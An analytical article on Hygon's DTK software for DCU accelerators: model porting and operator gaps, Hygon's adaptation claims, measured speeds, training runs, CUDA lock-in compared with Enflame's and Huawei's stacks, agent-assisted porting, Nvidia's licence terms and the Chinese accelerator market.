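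The adapted engines also lag behind the original versions. According to the SCNet guide, new DTK versions appear each April and October, while developers release new models throughout the year. The Qwen2.5 user could run the model on vLLM 0.5.0, which is older than Qwen2.5, because Qwen2.5 has the same basic structure as Qwen2. A model with a new kind of attention would have needed a newer engine.

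Missing or faulty operators cause more trouble in training than in serving, because training also needs each operator's backward pass, which computes the gradients used to adjust the model's weights. The JuZhou Team's *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem in training a text-to-image model on K100 AI cards. The team started from the vendor's PyTorch container and had to update it for common libraries. Several operators gave inaccurate results or had no working backward pass. The team patched them with Sugon's engineers, whose help few users could count on, and checked the gradients through the whole model.

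A card may also lack a number format that the model uses. Many recent models store weights in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that older accelerators cannot calculate with directly. Chen and colleagues had this problem with DeepSeek V4 Flash on Nvidia's A800. The existing code converted whole arrays to a larger format before multiplying them, and the card ran out of memory. Their agent wrote a Triton kernel that converts and uses one small block at a time. The K100 AI probably needs a similar workaround, since the JuZhou Team's specifications for it list FP16 and BF16 speeds but no FP8 speed.

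According to an answer in the vLLM forum thread *How to run a model use heterogeneous GPUs*, unmodified vLLM cannot run a single model across both DCUs and Nvidia GPUs. Someone with two DCUs, an A800 and an A100 could instead run a separate copy of the model on each type of card and divide incoming requests between them.

### Sharing one DCU among jobs

A small model can leave most of a 64-gigabyte card's memory unused. HAMi, an open-source tool for the container-management system Kubernetes, lets several jobs share one DCU. Each job requests an amount of memory and a percentage of the card's compute units. In HAMi's example, a container gets 2,000 mebibytes and 60% of the units, and the monitoring tool inside the container shows only that much memory. Users can also request or avoid a particular type of card.

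The example suits a small image classifier. A 7-billion-parameter language model would need perhaps 20 gigabytes of memory, so three copies could fit on one card. However, HAMi has no setting for memory bandwidth, which token generation depends on heavily, so the copies could slow one another down even if each stays within its limits.

Sharing a DCU requires a "vDCU" version of the driver, which the user may have to request from the supplier. HAMi's installation example uses one from DTK 22.10.1, so anyone with a newer card may want to ask about compatibility first. A container can have only one shared DCU, so a model spread over several cards needs whole cards.

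### What "adapted" means

In its 2025 annual report, Hygon (海光信息) claims to have fully adapted and jointly tuned 365 mainstream large models, covering 99% of the world's "non-closed" models. AI云科技汇's *海光信息杜夏威：全栈软件协同，赋能产业Token化* (2026) reports that Du Xiawei (杜夏威), the head of Hygon's intelligent computing products, told a conference that the company had "deeply optimised" more than 400 models by July 2026.

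The 99% can't be a share of all published models. If 365 models were 99% of the total, only about 369 would exist, but the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts more than a million. Most of those are variants of a few hundred basic designs, so Hygon may be counting designs or weighting models by usage. Either method could legitimately give a high percentage, but Hygon doesn't explain its calculation.

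The annual report's examples also include ChatGPT, alongside DeepSeek and Qwen3. OpenAI has not published the weights of the main models behind ChatGPT, so Hygon could not have adapted those for its customers. The writer may have meant gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. That would be a careless label more than a false claim, but it suggests that nobody checked the list closely.

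Hygon's statement about DeepSeek in early 2025 helps clarify what "adapted" means. The company had just finished work on Janus-Pro, its third DeepSeek model after V3 and R1, and it offered the models for download. According to a report on the chip-industry site Laoyaoba, the models could run directly on DCUs without much adaptation, and Hygon's engineers mainly checked accuracy and improved speed. This is plausible, at least for getting a model to start, because a model built from standard PyTorch operations should start on any card with a good PyTorch build.

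Besides starting a model, serving it requires choosing a number format, dividing the model among servers and making communication between them fast enough. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and comes in FP8, so its weights take about 671 gigabytes, more than the 512 gigabytes that eight 64-gigabyte cards hold. Converted to a 16-bit format, the weights would need at least 21 such cards before counting any KV cache. The Laoyaoba report doesn't give the type of card, the number of cards or the precision.

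Chen and colleagues' later work casts doubt on a general claim that new DeepSeek models need little adaptation. To run V4 Flash on the K100 AI, their agents worked from the manufacturer's copy of SGLang for the newer BW1000 and used the original SGLang as a reference. Support for a model on one DCU therefore doesn't guarantee support on another. A buyer who hears that Hygon has adapted a model should ask for the exact card, engine version and precision, and for accuracy and speed results from the same installation.

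### Measured speed

Independent speed figures for language models on DCUs are scarce, and Hygon's model counts come without any. Chen and colleagues, who work mostly at Pazhou Laboratory, provide the most useful ones. They compare their first correct version of DeepSeek V4 Flash on the K100 AI with the final, optimised one:

| Workload | Time to first token | Time per later token | Final speed per request |
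|---|---|---|---|
| One request, 128k-token context | 187 s → 140 s | 113 ms → 43 ms | 23 tokens/s |
| Eight requests at once, 32k-token context | 268 s → 204 s | 196 ms → 109 ms | 9 tokens/s |

Generating 23 tokens per second is faster than most people read. The main problem is the wait before the first token, which is still more than two minutes after optimisation. For a 1,000-token answer to the longest prompt, optimisation cut the total time from about 300 seconds to 183. This 1.6-fold improvement is well below the 2.65-fold gain in token generation that Chen and colleagues emphasise. The first token would arrive much sooner with shorter prompts, but the published DCU results don't include any.

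The gains also depend on the starting point, and a first working version is often slow. Chen and colleagues don't give the number of DCUs, so readers can't calculate the speed per card or the cost per token. They tested the same model on the A800, but the individual results they publish are for prompts of one or two thousand tokens. Readers can't use the two sets of figures to compare a DCU with an Nvidia GPU.

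In accuracy tests, the final version correctly answered 66.2% of GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 95.5% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A badly broken port would not score that well. But a small loss of accuracy could easily go unnoticed, because GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, giving a margin of error of about ±6.6 percentage points, and there is no score from an Nvidia installation with the same settings.

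### Training on DCUs

JuZhou 1.0 has the best-documented recent training run on DCUs, although it is an image model with only 385 million parameters in its main network. The JuZhou Team trained it on 224 K100 AI cards in 56 servers. In the longest stage, the cards processed 2,688 images per step for 150,000 steps. That is about 400 million images, or 45 passes through the training set. The team then used 160 cards to teach the model to produce an image in four steps instead of 28.

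The trained model scored 0.70 on GenEval, a test of how well images match their descriptions, against 0.55 for the much larger SDXL. This score is reasonable evidence that the patched operators worked, because serious gradient errors would probably have ruined the result. The team evaluated the model on Nvidia V100s for a consistent comparison. It reports "high throughput" during training but doesn't give images per second, training time or an Nvidia baseline.

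Training large language models takes more memory and more communication between cards. The usual methods need about 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimiser state. JuZhou's main network therefore needed around 6 gigabytes, so every card could hold a complete copy and exchange only gradients with the others. A model with 100 billion parameters would need 1.6 terabytes, or at least 25 cards for a single copy, and those cards would have to exchange data throughout every step. 海光信息 claims in its annual report to support training at that scale, but it does not name a model or give a card count or measured speed.

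## Whether DTK loosens CUDA's hold in China

DTK makes it much easier to move existing CUDA code off Nvidia hardware if the source is available. But CUDA lock-in also comes from libraries, tools and skills. DCU sales don't prove that customers chose the chips for their software, because many Chinese buyers can't get the Nvidia chips they want or are under pressure to buy Chinese ones.

### The parts of CUDA lock-in

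DTK helps most with existing code. A laboratory that owns the source of a CUDA program can recompile or translate it, and the lattice QCD and FBPIC ports are good evidence that this works even for large or awkward programs. The laboratory still has to test and tune the result, and repeat some of that work when the original program changes.

Skills carry over almost as well. CUDA has more than four million developers, according to *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市申请文件的审核问询函之回复报告* (上海燧原科技, 2026), the reply by Hygon's Shanghai competitor Enflame (燧原科技) to the Shanghai exchange's questions about its planned listing. Any of them could read HIP code on the first day, but they would have to relearn how to make it fast, and far fewer people could help them with an obscure error on a DCU.

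DTK only partly replaces CUDA's libraries. It has counterparts for the standard ones, so a program that uses only those loses little by switching. But Nvidia also supplies many specialised libraries, and other companies sell compiled ones. Each of these needs its own replacement, often for few users.

New research code varies more in how easily it moves to DTK. A model written in ordinary PyTorch usually moves easily, but a kernel such as FlashAttention-3, which relies on features of Nvidia's Hopper chips, needs a new version for any other hardware.

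DTK helps least with systems of many chips. It supplies the communication library, but how fast the chips exchange data depends on the links, switches and network. Nvidia designs those together with its GPUs and sells whole racks, such as the 72-GPU NVL72. Sugon's competing system, scaleX, puts 640 accelerators in one cabinet. According to 环球网, it is meant to accept several brands, including Moore Threads' cards and Hygon's DCUs. According to another 环球网 report, Hygon kept a cluster of 10,000 DCUs running stably, but the report includes no figure for how efficiently the cards worked together. Enflame, which has an interest in sounding optimistic, concedes that foreign chips still dominate the initial training of models with trillions of parameters.

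### The case for compatibility

Hygon's main argument, which it made to 环球网 at a China Mobile conference in 2025, is that DCUs work so well with mainstream AI frameworks that users can move applications without rewriting code. This fairly describes many PyTorch programs, but not FBPIC. A company that runs both Nvidia GPUs and DCUs gains the most, because it can fix a bug once and rebuild for both.

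The other argument is that a chip that accepts code similar to Nvidia's should get new open-source AI work sooner, because researchers publish most of it for Nvidia GPUs first. Hygon said it had adapted, deployed and tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, the day the model came out (每日经济新闻, *海光DCU适配Kimi K3*, 2026). In October it announced same-day support for StepFun's Step 5 Preview (东方财富网, *海光DCU完成阶跃星辰Step 5 Preview开源适配*, 2026).

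These announcements are less informative than they look. StepFun launched its model on 20 September and released the weights on 15 October, so Hygon may have had 25 days to prepare. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which even at four bits each would fill at least 22 cards of 64 gigabytes, and Hygon's brief announcement gives neither a card count nor a speed. Chips without CUDA compatibility can also support new models quickly. Huawei and Cambricon both announced support for DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp on the day of its release in September 2025. Early access to a model and engineers ready to work on it may matter as much as the programming interface.

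A better argument is that a general-purpose GPU is more likely to run whatever workloads emerge after its purchase. Zou Xuan (邹翾), a vice-president of the Chinese GPU maker Iluvatar CoreX (天数智芯), points out in 雷峰网's *天数智芯天垓300实测对标H200，国产GPU接下来拼什么？* (2026) that models and algorithms keep changing, while specialised hardware does best on fixed workloads. This argument is about the chip's architecture, but that architecture also makes a CUDA-like stack practical.

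### The case against it

Enflame makes the fullest case against CUDA compatibility. It designs chips specifically for AI and has its own software stack, TopsRider. In its reply to the exchange, it had to explain why it didn't follow CUDA.

Its main point is that Nvidia controls the interface. Nvidia decides when to add features, and once developers start using a new one, compatible chips lag until their makers support it. The published record on DTK supports this, since the last CUDA version Sugon named in connection with DTK is well behind Nvidia's current one. The delay matters less to a laboratory running a stable simulation than to a team that wants the newest attention kernels.

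Enflame also argues that compatibility strengthens Nvidia's monopoly because developers keep writing CUDA. This is partly an advantage for customers, who can return to Nvidia if the DCU proves unsatisfactory because their code still compiles for Nvidia hardware. A ministry that wants independence from Nvidia would consider this a failure. Converting the code to HIP only partly solves the problem, because AMD controls HIP and designed it to resemble CUDA.

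Enflame also argues, less convincingly, that a compatible chip inherits CUDA's bugs and has to wait for Nvidia to fix them. That can happen when a program relies on a quirk in CUDA's behaviour, but DTK uses its own compiler and libraries, so a bug in Nvidia's matrix library should not appear on a DCU.

One objection is that CUDA compatibility is losing its value. Enflame says Chinese developers have narrowed their choice of base models from nearly a hundred to about ten, all of them Transformers. A chip maker that writes fast operators for those ten covers most AI applications. Enflame offers about 1,600 such operators and says that moving a CUDA application of medium difficulty takes one person-day. It lists the same figure for its rival Moore Threads, which, unlike Enflame, advertises CUDA compatibility.

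If both figures are right, compatibility saves almost nothing on that kind of job. But Enflame's examples are a camera app's virtual clothing feature and the launch of a language-model application, and in both a framework probably hides most of the CUDA code. Moving a plasma simulation to an AI-only chip would take longer than a day. The argument is therefore strong for serving popular language models but weak for scientific computing, where thousands of programs have little in common.

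Enflame's plans also complicate its case against CUDA compatibility, because the company is making its chips more familiar to CUDA programmers. It has added hardware multithreading to its fourth-generation chip and plans for the fifth to support running one instruction across many threads, as Nvidia's chips do. It also promises customers that they can keep their CUDA programming habits.

### Huawei and the tools that bypass CUDA

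Huawei's Ascend accelerators are the most important test, because their software stack, CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks), doesn't imitate CUDA. Programmers have to learn a different language, Ascend C, to write kernels for them. Yet Huawei shipped more AI cards in 2025 than any other Chinese maker, according to IDC figures that Enflame cites, while Chinese makers of GPGPUs had relatively small shares. CUDA compatibility is therefore not necessary for success in China. Huawei's lead doesn't show that customers preferred CANN, since the company also has a huge engineering staff and long relationships with state buyers.

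Enflame's comparison of smaller listed or soon-to-be-listed companies gives a similar picture:

| Company | Software | 2025 revenue, billion yuan | Main AI-chip customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | Own stack | 6.50 | Internet companies and others |
| MetaX | CUDA-compatible | 1.64 | Mostly outside the internet industry |
| Moore Threads | CUDA-compatible | 1.51 | Mostly outside the internet industry |
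| Enflame | Own stack | 0.99 | Internet companies and others |

Large internet companies have the engineers to adapt software to an unfamiliar chip, so they can choose chips on price and speed. Smaller organisations benefit more from compatibility. This difference would explain the last column, though four companies are too few to prove it, and Enflame chose the categories.

Huawei has also tried to attract outside developers. In August 2025 it approved a plan to open-source CANN, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Open-Sources CANN Toolkit for Ascend AI GPUs* (2025). It has since had help from DeepSeek, an influential user, which released an Ascend version of TileLang on 30 September 2026. In TileLang, programmers describe operations on blocks of data and leave much of the chip-specific detail to the compiler. 龙's *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限* reports that DeepSeek already used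 TileLang on Nvidia GPUs for most of the operators in training its V4 models. DeepSeek now has a fast Ascend version of every TileLang operator it uses in training, and says that its main calculation and communication components come close to the hardware's limits in several key tests.

Writing kernels in TileLang threatens CUDA more than another compatible chip would, because Nvidia no longer controls the language developers use. But DeepSeek and Huawei worked closely together to get these results on Ascend, and another chip would need its own compiler support and tuning. The subtitle of 雷峰网's *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！* (2026) therefore overstates the portability in promising one set of code for every chip.

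Hygon could benefit too, because Triton and TileLang can both generate code for AMD GPUs, which should give Hygon's compiler engineers a head start. FlagOS, a project of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, builds a shared library of Triton operators for many brands of chip. But if AI developers adopt these tools widely, DTK's resemblance to CUDA will matter less for new AI kernels, and Hygon will have to compete on how well its compiler uses the chip. Older scientific code in CUDA C++ will still need something like DTK.

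### Cheaper porting with AI agents

AI coding agents could weaken lock-in for every chip by doing the translation and tuning that engineers do now. The best evidence for DCUs is still Chen and colleagues' work, in which agents ported and tuned DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Iluvatar has built agents into its own software. In October 2026 it told 雷峰网 that moving a customer's application usually takes hours, while optimising it takes several days to a week. Its agents read performance measurements, look for the bottleneck and propose a new kernel, which the system compiles, checks and times on the real chip. In one demonstration, the agents cut the time to set up a complete model service from about an hour to 20 minutes, with a person typing only two instructions.

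The demonstration measures installation, but an hour of installation was never much of a barrier. The days spent on optimisation are a larger one, and Iluvatar gives no before-and-after figure for them. Its vice-president Shi Jiasheng (石加圣) also stresses that the compiler, runtime, libraries and performance tools remain the foundation. An agent can't tune a kernel properly if the compiler is faulty or the profiler gives misleading readings.

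Hygon seems to be moving in the same direction, as its GitHub account includes a repository called SkillHub, probably for instructions that agents can follow. Easier porting would bring more software to DCUs, but it would help Hygon's competitors Huawei and Enflame more, because their software differs more from CUDA. DTK would keep some advantage for as long as checking a port takes more work than writing it, since code that stays close to the original is easier to compare with it.

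### What Nvidia's licence restricts

Nvidia's licence for the CUDA toolkit bars users from reverse engineering, decompiling or disassembling output generated with the toolkit "for the purpose of translating such output artifacts to target a non-NVIDIA platform". The restriction became widely known in March 2024, when developers noticed it in the files that come with the toolkit. The output it covers includes the PTX and machine code that Nvidia's compiler produces, so the restriction is much more relevant to software such as ZLUDA, which runs compiled CUDA programs on AMD GPUs, than to DTK.

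Recompiling one's own source code is different, because Nvidia's compiler need never have processed it. GPUFusion and HIPIFY both start from source code, so neither has to reverse-engineer Nvidia's compiler output. Developers still need permission to use code they don't own, including Nvidia's headers, which `hipify-clang` requires and which have their own licence terms.

Copying the names and behaviour of CUDA functions raises a separate copyright question. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the US Supreme Court found that Google's reuse of part of Java's programming interface was fair use. The ruling helps anyone defending a compatible interface in the United States, but it rested on the facts of that case and doesn't bind Chinese courts.

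The practical risk is greatest when a team has only a compiled CUDA library. The clause describes decompiling that library to build a DCU version, even if an AI agent does the work. The team should write any replacement from public documentation. It should also check the licence of the toolkit release involved, because Nvidia can change the wording.

### How far Hygon has opened its stack

海光信息 says in its 2025 annual report that it released a major upgrade of its software stack and declared the stack fully open. It also says in a plan for shareholders, *2025年度“提质增效重回报”行动方案年度评估报告暨2026年度“提质增效重回报”行动方案* (2026), that it has fully opened its core software products. Neither passage names a licence or says where to find the source code.

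In July 2026, Hygon's GitHub account (海光信息) had five public repositories, none of which contained DTK or components such as its compiler and matrix library. The most useful one for DCU owners was a "cookbook" on deploying and tuning AI models. Two others were copies of outside projects, the serving system Mooncake and the job scheduler Volcano. Hygon may publish code elsewhere, such as on its own developer site.

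Hygon seems to use "open" to mean that others can build on its products. When it announced an "open computing architecture" in August 2026, it described the software part as support for more than a hundred AI frameworks, according to 快科技's *让算力直接变成Token！海光首发开放计算架构* (2026). Framework support is useful, but it doesn't let a customer repair a faulty operator; the JuZhou Team needed help from Sugon's engineers for that. A customer who depends on a closed DTK has replaced some dependence on Nvidia with dependence on Hygon, although HIP code can still move to AMD hardware.

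Hygon has set up a laboratory with more than 30 companies that plans to spend over one billion yuan in three years. One of its first three projects is a common base software stack for Chinese accelerators. If it succeeds, developers could support several Chinese chips at once. Competing chip makers would first have to agree on an interface, and each has already invested in its own.

### Who buys DCUs, and why

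Hygon's annual report lists DCU users including the State Taxation Administration, the customs administration, local governments, several state-owned banks, internet companies and the three big telecom operators. It lists more than 300 uses in over 20 industries but gives no card count for any customer.

Hygon's revenue rose 57% in 2025 to 14.4 billion yuan, but that includes server processors, and the company doesn't publish DCU sales separately. Enflame cites an estimate of 378 billion yuan for China's AI accelerator market that year, so DCUs would have had less than 4% of it even if they had made up all of Hygon's revenue. Their true share was probably well below that, though the comparison is inexact because Hygon's revenue and the market estimate may be based on prices at different points in the supply chain.

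One related company bought 57% of what Hygon sold, and the top five customers bought 90%. The report doesn't name this largest customer but says it bought more for a special project. Sugon, Hygon's largest shareholder, is an obvious candidate. Most of Hygon's direct customers are server makers, so its revenue is weak evidence of how many programmers use DTK or how satisfied they are.

Nvidia still led the market in 2025, with about 2.2 million of the roughly four million AI cards shipped in China, or 55%. Chinese makers together had about 41%. US export controls have kept Nvidia's most advanced chips out of China since 2022. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. Chinese authorities have discouraged purchases from Nvidia. Government decisions can therefore change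 Nvidia's sales sharply within a year for reasons unrelated to CUDA, and card counts for the whole of 2026 will be a better guide to its position in China than any single approval or ban.

Much of the demand for Chinese chips comes from policy. Telecom operators, government bodies, banks and state-owned companies firmly require domestic hardware, according to Enflame, and buy much of it through public tenders. Customers outside the internet industry made up about 47% of the market in 2025. DTK can be a good reason for a tax office that must buy a Chinese accelerator to choose Hygon over Huawei, but the office would have had to leave Nvidia anyway.

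Internet companies have more freedom, and cloud rental could provide a cleaner test. In August 2026 the cloud provider UCloud put servers with Hygon's Tianxi accelerators on its public platform, reportedly the first large public-cloud deployment of that series, according to TechNode's *UCloud brings Hygon's Tianxi AI accelerators to public cloud* (2026). The companies didn't disclose how many cards they had installed or which services would use them. If customers who can also rent Nvidia GPUs keep renting DCUs at a similar cost per job, that will be better evidence for DTK than government contracts.
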